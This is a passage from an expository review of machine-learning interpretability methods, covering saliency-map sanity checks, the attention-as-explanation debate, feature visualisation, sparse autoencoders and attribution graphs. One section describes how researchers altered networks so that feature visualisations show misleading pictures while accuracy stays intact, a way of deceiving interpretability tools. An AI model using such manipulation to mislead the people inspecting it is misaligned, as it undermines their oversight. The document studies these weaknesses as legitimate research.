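Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example images, but these are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a model has learned. For ordinary photographs, though, an analyst still can't use its maps to tell a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, because both gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed their version.

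Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that noise scores very well, because the test gives higher scores when the maps before and after randomisation are less similar, and two maps of random dots have very little in common. Gradient maps of large networks are noisy, which may be partly why they pass.

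The second problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a correct map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In networks with connections that skip layers, Binder and colleagues found that even the class scores stayed correlated after they randomised a layer. They also covered the regions with the highest heatmap values with a blurred copy of the image and recorded the change in the prediction. Guided Backpropagation did much better in this test than gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

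Neither group disputes that a map should depend on the model. Together, their objections mean that a method may fail the test without ignoring the model, or pass it and still produce a wrong map.

Researchers still use the test on current vision models, usually as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a standard measure of fidelity to the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites its shortcomings and uses it only as a supplementary check. New methods tend to pass it. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), randomisation destroyed the maps of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that the regions its method selected in 100 photographs overlapped by only about 4% with those for a fully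 random network. The two sets of maps still had a correlation of 0.28, so some of their structure may come from the image itself. Using a larger model does not remove the need for such checks, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) finds that size does not reliably improve how well explanations locate objects.

### What an attention weight multiplies

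An attention layer combines information from different words. It computes a vector vₜ (a list of numbers) for each word and a weight αₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1. It then multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results:

output of the layer = Σₜ αₜvₜ

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute attention weights in many layers, with several sets of weights in each layer. A heatmap shows one set or an average of several.

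A large attention weight may have little effect on the output, because its effect depends on the vector it multiplies. Suppose three words have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the rest of the network converts their vectors into 0, 5 and 5 points of a score. The score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, and the word with 80% of the attention contributes nothing. If each vector is worth 2 points, the score is 2 for any set of weights, because the weights sum to 1. Earlier layers have also mixed information from other words into each vector, so a large weight on the position of "film" may pass on information about "boring".

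### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They compared how attention weights and gradients ranked the words, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts from two newsgroups. In a simpler network, where each vector depends on only one word, it was about 0.65 for both. This higher agreement supports the explanation that mixing information between words makes the weights misleading.

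Jain and Wallace then changed the weights without changing the vectors. In one negative film review, the model's attention was mostly on the word "waste". Moving it to "was" gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. For many other texts, they also found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words clearly indicate the diagnosis.

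Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text. In a real model, a trained component computes the weights, and nobody had shown that it could produce the hand-set ones. They also argued that attention weights can be an explanation without being the only one.

Their own experiments supported both sides. When they gave every word the same weight, accuracy on the two news tasks hardly fell. The attention layer contributed very little on those tasks, so changing its weights could not reveal much. On four other datasets, they trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. It succeeded, although its weights were less extreme than those set by hand.

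They then tested whether the weights helped a simpler network that processes each word separately. They report accuracy as an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Weights supplied to the simpler network | Diabetes records | Film reviews | Anaemia records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.873 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| Weights from the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.932 |

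Except for the anaemia records, the original weights were far more useful than the alternatives, so they contain information about which words matter for the task, but they don't necessarily show which words led to a particular prediction. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients convincing, and they accept that the alternatives should worry anyone who expects attention to reveal the one true link between inputs and outputs.

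The alternative attention weights may also be easier to find for yes-or-no questions, where many combinations of vectors produce the same single number. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's training procedure to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the procedure failed to produce different attention weights.

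These results may not apply to current language models, which generate text and have many attention layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) makes this point and describes a more direct test on GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-3.2 models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The researchers first confirm that their intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

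*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the word was hardest to avoid, the forbidden word in the instruction got an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" got 0.006 either way. An attention heatmap would therefore not have shown whether the model would obey, although these are averages over many sets of weights and could hide a difference in a few. The paper describes attention as a routing signal that does not directly indicate which information the model uses.

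### Sensitivity, use and truth

A red patch on a heatmap can suggest that the output would change if the patch changed, that the model used the patch to reach its output, or that the patch shows what makes the label true. The maps support these readings to different degrees:

| Map | Where is the model sensitive? | What did the model use? | What makes the label true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Supported for very small changes | Not supported, since the slope can be zero for a feature the output depends on | Not supported |
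| Integrated gradients | Not supported | Supported relative to the chosen baseline and path | Not supported |
| Grad-CAM | Not supported for individual pixels | Roughly supported, for regions in the last convolutional layer | Not supported |
| Attention weights | Not supported | Supported only for the proportions in which one layer combined its vectors | Not supported |

In the blood-pressure example, integrated gradients with an average patient as the baseline gives the same contributions as marginal Shapley values. It therefore credits the dose, as the plain gradient does, even though the dose has no effect on the severity.

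Pixels in a chest X-ray are like the dose, because the disease affects the image and not the other way round. Painting over a shadow on the lung could change the prediction but not the patient's health. A pixel can therefore only be evidence of what makes the label true. It may show damage from the disease, or something that merely accompanies the disease in the training data, such as a marker used by a hospital with many severe cases. If the model relies on the marker, a good map highlights it, but a reader needs to know what the disease looks like to recognise that the marker is the wrong evidence.

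### Comparing maps with radiologists

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from a hospital in the United States. They tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, as well as from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings in the Stanford images, they checked whether the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5% of the findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When radiologists marked a single point, it lay inside the area 88.8% of the time.

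The results varied widely between conditions. In images from the training hospital, the convolutional network's map peaked in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts, which are large targets. In the Hanoi images, it did so for only 5.3% of cases of thickening in the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

A map can miss the finding because the model used something else or because the map misrepresents the model, and the comparison cannot distinguish the two. For the transformer, misrepresentation is a likely explanation. Grad-CAM agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP about how much the model's evidence was concentrated in the chest, while LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well. Yet both models' Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test. Randomising only the final layer reduced the correlation between the new maps and the originals to about zero.

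An earlier comparison was more favourable. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as other radiologists' gaze did. But radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so a map can resemble their gaze without showing where the disease is.

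Hospitals would benefit most from heatmaps that revealed wrong predictions. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, 47% to 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms, depending on the model and hospital. The researchers tested whether a map's concentration on the chest could separate correct findings from false alarms. At the training hospital, it did about as well as guessing (an AUC of 0.5), with an AUC of 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer. The models' own confidence did better, at 0.65 and 0.66.

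In Hanoi, concentration became useful for detecting the convolutional network's errors, with an AUC of 0.62, but confidence was still better at 0.69. Keeping the more confident half of this network's findings reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong than others with the same confidence. This relationship was reversed in Hanoi, so a combined score based on it made error detection worse there.

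Concentration on the chest is a coarse measure because a heatmap can highlight only areas inside the chest and still miss the disease. A stricter measure would require the disease's location, which a hospital does not know when it uses the model on a new patient.

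## What do displays of neurons, features and circuits show?

A heatmap shows which parts of an input matter to a prediction, but not what the network computes to reach it. A neural network turns an input into a prediction through layers of neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Mechanistic interpretability studies what these activations stand for and how they combine. Its researchers also use "feature" to mean a pattern that the network has learned to detect, such as fur in a photograph or a mention of Texas in a text. The term "learned feature" distinguishes these patterns from a model's input variables.

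### Images that excite a neuron

Feature visualisation produces an artificial image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The software starts from random noise and changes all the pixels slightly, over and over, in the direction that raises the activation a:

new image = old image + step size × ∂a/∂(image)

Researchers usually add penalties that favour natural-looking images. For the two-pixel edge detector, which subtracts the right pixel from the left one, the procedure produces a white pixel on the left and a black one on the right. A reader can learn everything about the detector from that picture. A neuron deep in a large network computes a far more complicated function, and its picture shows only one input for which that function is high.

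Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that such a picture can be unrelated to how the neuron responds to real photographs. In their example, one neuron in Inception-V1, a network that recognises objects, responds to feathers and another to donuts. They added a classifier that distinguishes natural images from the artificial ones that arise during feature visualisation, and a new neuron that copies the feather neuron for natural images and the donut neuron for artificial ones. Visualising the new neuron produces a picture of a donut, although in real photographs it responds only to feathers.

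Repeating this for every neuron in the last layer swapped all the pictures around, and a small modification made the neurons display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier was right 99.5% of the time. An insurer could use a similar trick to flatten a partial dependence plot, since both tricks rely on the tool querying the model with inputs that never occur in practice.

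Their second method needs no classifier. It adds a term that stays at zero until a neuron's activation exceeds the range that photographs produce, so the neuron works as before within that range. Artificial images usually activate the neuron much more strongly, and the added term then determines the picture. In a ResNet-50, another image classifier, the method made all 512 units of one layer produce almost the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

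Few network owners want to deceive researchers in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined unaltered networks. If a picture for a "cat" neuron explains how the network handles cats, feeding the picture back into the network should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processes the pictures and the photographs largely along different paths. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, though they still consider it useful for studying a network's parts. The picture correctly shows one input that excites the neuron, but the neuron may respond to real images for a different reason.

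Geirhos and colleagues also prove that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. A researcher would already have to know a lot about the network to be sure that a picture is reliable.

### Lists of the strongest examples

A simpler display uses real inputs. The researcher runs the network on a large dataset, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate a neuron, and reads the top of the list. If the top ten sentences are all about music, the neuron seems to detect music.

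A list of inputs ranked by a neuron's activation shows a correlation between the inputs and the activation. Suppose a small network computes f = B + 0.5D, with one neuron whose activation equals the blood pressure B and another whose activation equals the dose D. Patients with a dose of 4.9, two standard deviations above average, have an average salt intake of 1.3 and an average blood pressure of 1.6, while the averages for all patients are 0. The top of the dose neuron's list would therefore show patients who eat a lot of salt and have high blood pressure. A reader could easily name it the blood-pressure neuron, although changing a patient's blood pressure would not change its activation.

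The list also depends on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 of the last layer were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. The top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each list suggests a clear meaning, and a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt it.

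To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random mixture of all the neurons | 33 | 82% |
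| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. The random mixtures did as well as the neurons, so a readable list is not evidence that the network uses the neuron as a unit of meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four datasets also occupy different regions of activation space, which explains why the pattern changes between them.

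Some of the patterns held in more than one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often a word's frequency steadily rose or fell with a neuron's activation. This happened for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia question-answering data, but for only 7.4% in both. They advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets.

The 2024 paper *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* replies to this criticism. It studies neurons that raise the probability of a particular next word, and these neurons should mean the same thing in any context. Its examples also come from a diverse collection of texts, with the top examples in each set drawn from at least two parts of the collection. The paper notes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activation only in one kind of text. These precautions help with the choice of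 dataset, but the top examples still show little about what the neuron does at ordinary activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so even a perfect list would be hard to label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate the concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models.

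The autoencoder takes the activations x at one place in the large network, converts them into a longer list of numbers z, and uses z to reconstruct x. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a model of brain recordings, describes the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b. Each number in z is the activation of one learned feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction in which that learned feature moves the reconstruction. A common loss function is:

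loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most of z at zero. The autoencoder in *Beyond Black Boxes* has no second term and instead keeps only the k largest numbers in z.

The second term can favour the wrong features. Suppose an autoencoder trained on two neurons has a feature for Texas in the direction (1, 0), one for France in the direction (0, 1), and one for music halfway between them, in the direction (0.71, 0.71). The activations (1, 1) could come from Texas and France together, each with a value of 1, or from music alone, with a value of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so training favours music. If the text was about a Texan in France, the display would wrongly show music even though the loss was as low as possible.

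Researchers usually present each learned feature on its own page. Ameisen and colleagues' pages show the texts that activate the feature most, with highlights coloured by the activation strength at each word, and other texts that activate it less strongly. The pages also list the words that the feature directly makes more or less likely as the next output. A person reads the page and writes a label for the feature, sometimes starting from one that a language model proposed.

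The labels can be wrong even where checking is easy. Ameisen and colleagues studied learned features that a language model uses to add numbers, and computed each feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was specifically for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such complete check exists for a concept like a harmful request.

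Learned features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that a model continued with the word "during", and no learned feature was active on all twelve. In some autoencoders, a specific learned feature takes over some of the cases a general one would cover, so the general feature represents something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". A page that shows only other American cities would not reveal that these two are excluded.

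### Readable results from random networks

No one can read millions of pages by hand, so researchers automate the check. A language model writes a label from the top examples, then a language model uses that label to predict which other texts activate the learned feature. The interpretability score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The scores were similar to those for trained models. The reason may be that a random network still gives each word its own set of activations. An autoencoder can then learn a feature that is active on the word "digital", for which "digital" is an accurate label. The structure comes from the text, just as the outline of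 a bird in a heatmap can come from the photograph.

A high score therefore shows that a label predicts when a learned feature is active, but not that the concept came from training or that the network uses it. Ameisen and colleagues report that their learned features score much better than single neurons and that scores improve with the number of learned features, but neither result shows how high a random network would have scored. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the missing baselines by comparing autoencoders with random ones.

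Experiments on trained networks can turn one correct answer into another by changing the network's activations. The random-network result does not undermine this evidence, because a random network cannot answer questions and so has no correct answer to change.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin. To find out which, they used the method from *Circuit Tracing* to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how learned features influence one another and the output.

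The graph describes a stand-in for the model. Besides its attention layers, a language model has layers known as multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process the information at each word. The stand-in replaces the neurons of the MLPs with learned features, 30 million of them for this model. Its training resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, except that each learned feature reads the activations at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the MLPs from that layer onwards:

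loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖² + sparsity penalty

Here y is the real output of an MLP and ŷ is the stand-in's prediction. To draw the graph for one prompt, the researchers take these steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights.
2. Run the stand-in with the same attention weights, and add an error term wherever its prediction differs from the original MLP's output.
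3. For each pair of active learned features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the weight that connects it to the later one. The product is the strength of the arrow between them.
4. Remove the learned features and arrows that contribute little to the output.
5. Put learned features with similar roles into groups by hand and label the groups.

If a "Texas" learned feature has an activation of 3 and its weight on a "say Austin" learned feature is 0.4, the arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" has a strength of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The strengths of all the arrows into a learned feature add up to its total input. The graph is therefore exact for the stand-in on this prompt, just as weights times values are exact for a linear model.

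For the Dallas prompt, the graph shows "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "capital" activating a group labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin", which raises the probability of the answer. So the stand-in works in two steps. The graph also contains direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised shortcut operates alongside these steps.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. They inhibited a group of learned features by setting the group's activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

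The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" produced a similar graph, with "California" in place of "Texas". In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Texas" group in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" group from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not American states, though some needed a stronger activation.

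### What the swap establishes

The text examples behind the label "Texas" show a correlation. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because its arrows describe the stand-in. The swap tests whether the original model's answer causally depends on an internal representation of the state. The result is good evidence that it does, since a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento".

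None of this is evidence about geography. If the training texts had falsely named Houston as the capital of Texas, the graph might have had the same shape with Houston at the end, and a swap could have worked equally well. Similarly, in the blood-pressure example, setting the dose neuron to 0 for the patient with a blood pressure of 1 and a dose of 4 lowers the predicted severity from 3 to 1. This shows that the neuron affects the prediction, but it doesn't show that the dose affects the disease. According to *Methods Overview*, learning about the data from a network's parts requires a theoretical reason to think that those parts reflect the data.

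Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The researchers chose the groups and labels before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. But the simplified diagrams still reflect their judgment about what matters.

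### How far the stand-in can be trusted

Without corrections, the stand-in often gives a different answer from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer research model, using texts where it predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest stand-in predicted the same word in 50% of cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest stand-in had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

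The error terms guarantee that the two models give identical outputs for the prompt in question, so this agreement does not show that the models work in the same way. The graph also does not show where an error term came from. When Ameisen and colleagues used a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software, almost everything in the graph at those words was an error term, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

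Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not that the model found it by searching for the word that had followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because option B is internally marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

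Size is also a problem, because the graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Standard pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The readable diagram with a handful of boxes simplifies the pruned graph further, and Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour their diagrams explain.

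### How an intervention can mislead

Some of the agreement between a graph and an experiment is automatic. Suppose the graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the probability of a word. With the attention weights fixed, inhibiting A almost has to weaken B, because the experiment uses the same weights as the arrow between them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the later effects, on C and on the word, are a real test of the graph. For the Dallas prompt, the weakening of "Texas" therefore supports the graph less than the change in the model's answer does.

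Interventions can also push a network into states that never occur naturally. To change the output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set activations to negative multiples of their usual values, or add learned features at well above their typical strength. They also tried the changes at different layers and typically used the layer with the largest effect. In the blood-pressure network, multiplying the dose neuron's activation by −2 for the patient above would correspond to a dose of −8, about seven standard deviations below the average for patients with the same blood pressure. A linear network would still respond predictably, but a large language model might respond to such an extreme activation in ways that reveal little about how it normally works.

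Results from the model's arithmetic show how easy it is to read too much into a change in its output. The model normally completes 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the learned features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. If the model were replacing the suppressed digit with the other one, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but it answered 91. The researchers therefore warn against taking the first result too seriously.

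A failed intervention is even harder to interpret, because a network may have a backup. Suppose the output is the larger of two neurons' activations, and both are 1. Setting either neuron to 0 leaves the output at 1, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Real networks can contain similar backups. The Dallas graph has a shortcut alongside the two-step path, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths for almost every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues add that an intervention could activate previously inactive parts of the network, which could dampen its effect.

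Switching off every learned feature in the graphs for 20 prompts tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions overall. The rank correlation between the predicted influence of one learned feature on another and the measured effect was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the intervention and much worse many layers later. A graph is therefore a better guide to which learned features influence each other than to the exact size of an effect, especially across many layers.

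### Several explanations for one network

An intervention can confirm a graph without ruling out others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how often this happens in networks that compute simple yes-or-no functions and are so small that every candidate explanation can be listed. They found that several circuits (parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own) could account for the same network, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed tests that compare the effects of interventions, and one algorithm could match different sets of internal activations.

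Two interpretations of a network can pass the same tests, as an invented example shows. The network outputs yes if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. It has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), and outputs yes if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

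According to one interpretation, h₁ counts the inputs that are 1, and h₂ corrects the count when both are 1. According to another, h₁ indicates whether at least one input is 1, h₂ indicates whether both are, and the network answers yes if only h₁ is active. If a researcher copied the value of either neuron from one case to another, as in the Dallas swap, both interpretations would correctly predict the network's answer for all six combinations of values.

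These interpretations are so similar that choosing the wrong one would do little harm. The choice can matter more when researchers find different circuits. If a network contains two copies of the same pathway and either is enough to produce a behaviour, one researcher may find the first copy and another the second. Both could show that their circuit reproduces the behaviour, but they would be wrong to call it the only mechanism. An auditor who removed only one copy of an unwanted mechanism would leave the behaviour intact.

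Large networks have too many candidate explanations to list, so nobody knows how many competing explanations a published attribution graph has. But Ameisen and colleagues show that the graph depends on the stand-in. They prompted the 18-layer model with "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it completes with "Denmark". With a stand-in whose learned features each affect only one layer, the graph contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" learned features in a row. Their usual stand-in merged these into the first layer, which shortened the graph but hid how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforced each other over several layers. Autoencoders raise the same difficulty. A 2025 paper that Heap and colleagues cite reports that those trained on the same data learn different features.

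Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation. This would rule out some rival explanations, but the invented network suggests that others can remain however many tests a researcher runs. That is acceptable for some purposes. For example, someone who only wants to predict the effect of a particular intervention can use any explanation that predicts it correctly.

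### Words a model is disposed to produce

A newer display needs no trained stand-in. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which translates the activations at one layer into a ranked list of words. It first computes how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ affects the activations at the final layer, and averages these slopes over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

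J = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

Multiplying the activations by J estimates their effect on the final layer, and the model's last step converts this estimate into a score for each word. Such activations tend to make the model produce the high-scoring words, now or later in the text. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the high-scoring words for the middle layers included "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway".

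Because J is an average of slopes, the list describes a tendency across many texts, not what the activations did in this one. A word could appear on the list without affecting the answer, and opposite effects in different contexts could cancel, as they do in a partial dependence curve. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also intervene by exchanging the strengths of two words' directions in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing how the output changes. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the patterns found with the lens causally affect how well the model does multi-step tasks. For example, once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

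Suppressing all these patterns left the model able to write fluently and recall simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. A large disturbance could have impaired reasoning regardless of what it removed, but this explanation is less likely because the patterns are smaller in magnitude than the model's other representations. Gurnee and colleagues compare the result to a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, according to which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. The result is about the model's computation, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report before publication.

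In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single word or word fragment, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. It also has more word directions than the activations have dimensions, so the same activations can be described as a mixture of many different sets of word directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a small number of words at a time, and acknowledge that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

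## How do people read these results, and what follows?

Even people who build models for a living can draw false conclusions from correctly computed results. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched and surveyed data scientists using SHAP and the plots of additive models. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) summarises their findings as widespread misuse. Most of the later experiments tested people with no training in machine learning.

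### Reading more than a result contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree. For each explanation, participants judged one statement it supported and one it left open. They understood feature importance and plots of the model's decision regions best, but also drew unsupported conclusions from them most readily. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who saw that the explanation left the matter open. The explanations described the models faithfully, so the errors came from how people interpreted them.

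In 2026, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to find out how such errors arise. A neural network had scored an application for a higher credit limit, and participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation and individual curves. They had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value helped or hurt, what would happen if that value increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation had enough information to answer all four questions, but participants rarely noticed this.

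All nine participants ranked the features by the slope or shape of their curves, although a feature with a steep curve can contribute nothing to a prediction. Four also assumed that the sign and size of a SHAP value showed how changing the feature would affect the score. Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these errors. Participants tended to stay with the explanation they found most intuitive and treated any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation.

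The researchers' own answer key marks it correct to add up the effects that the individual curves show for several features, which is doubtful because this works only if the features do not interact in the model. Suppose a model predicts the product of two coin flips and both are 1. Each curve shows that changing one flip to −1 lowers the prediction by 2, so adding the effects gives a prediction of −3 for changing both, but the model would predict 1.

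Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people, who saw either SHAP values or individual curves. One group got the explanation with a short note on what it shows. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question could not be answered from the explanation. For a third group, the chatbot also added an explanation that could be used to answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table gives the share of those six that participants answered correctly.

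| Help before the test | SHAP values | Individual curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants who used a chatbot for SHAP values also did better on the questions they could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell". But the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers had also given the chatbot a list of the misreadings from their interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of question.

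### From the prediction to the world

These questions were all about the applicant's score, not about whether a change would make the applicant more likely to repay. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, did test whether explaining a prediction changes what people believe about the world.

Participants imagined advising Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. Some were told that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for him, and some of this group also received counterfactual explanations, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. The study used nine factors, including plausible causes of a high salary (an advanced degree), likely consequences of one (the penthouse) and irrelevant things (an office plant). For each factor, participants rated how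 strongly they would recommend it to Tom and to what extent they expected people with it to earn more.

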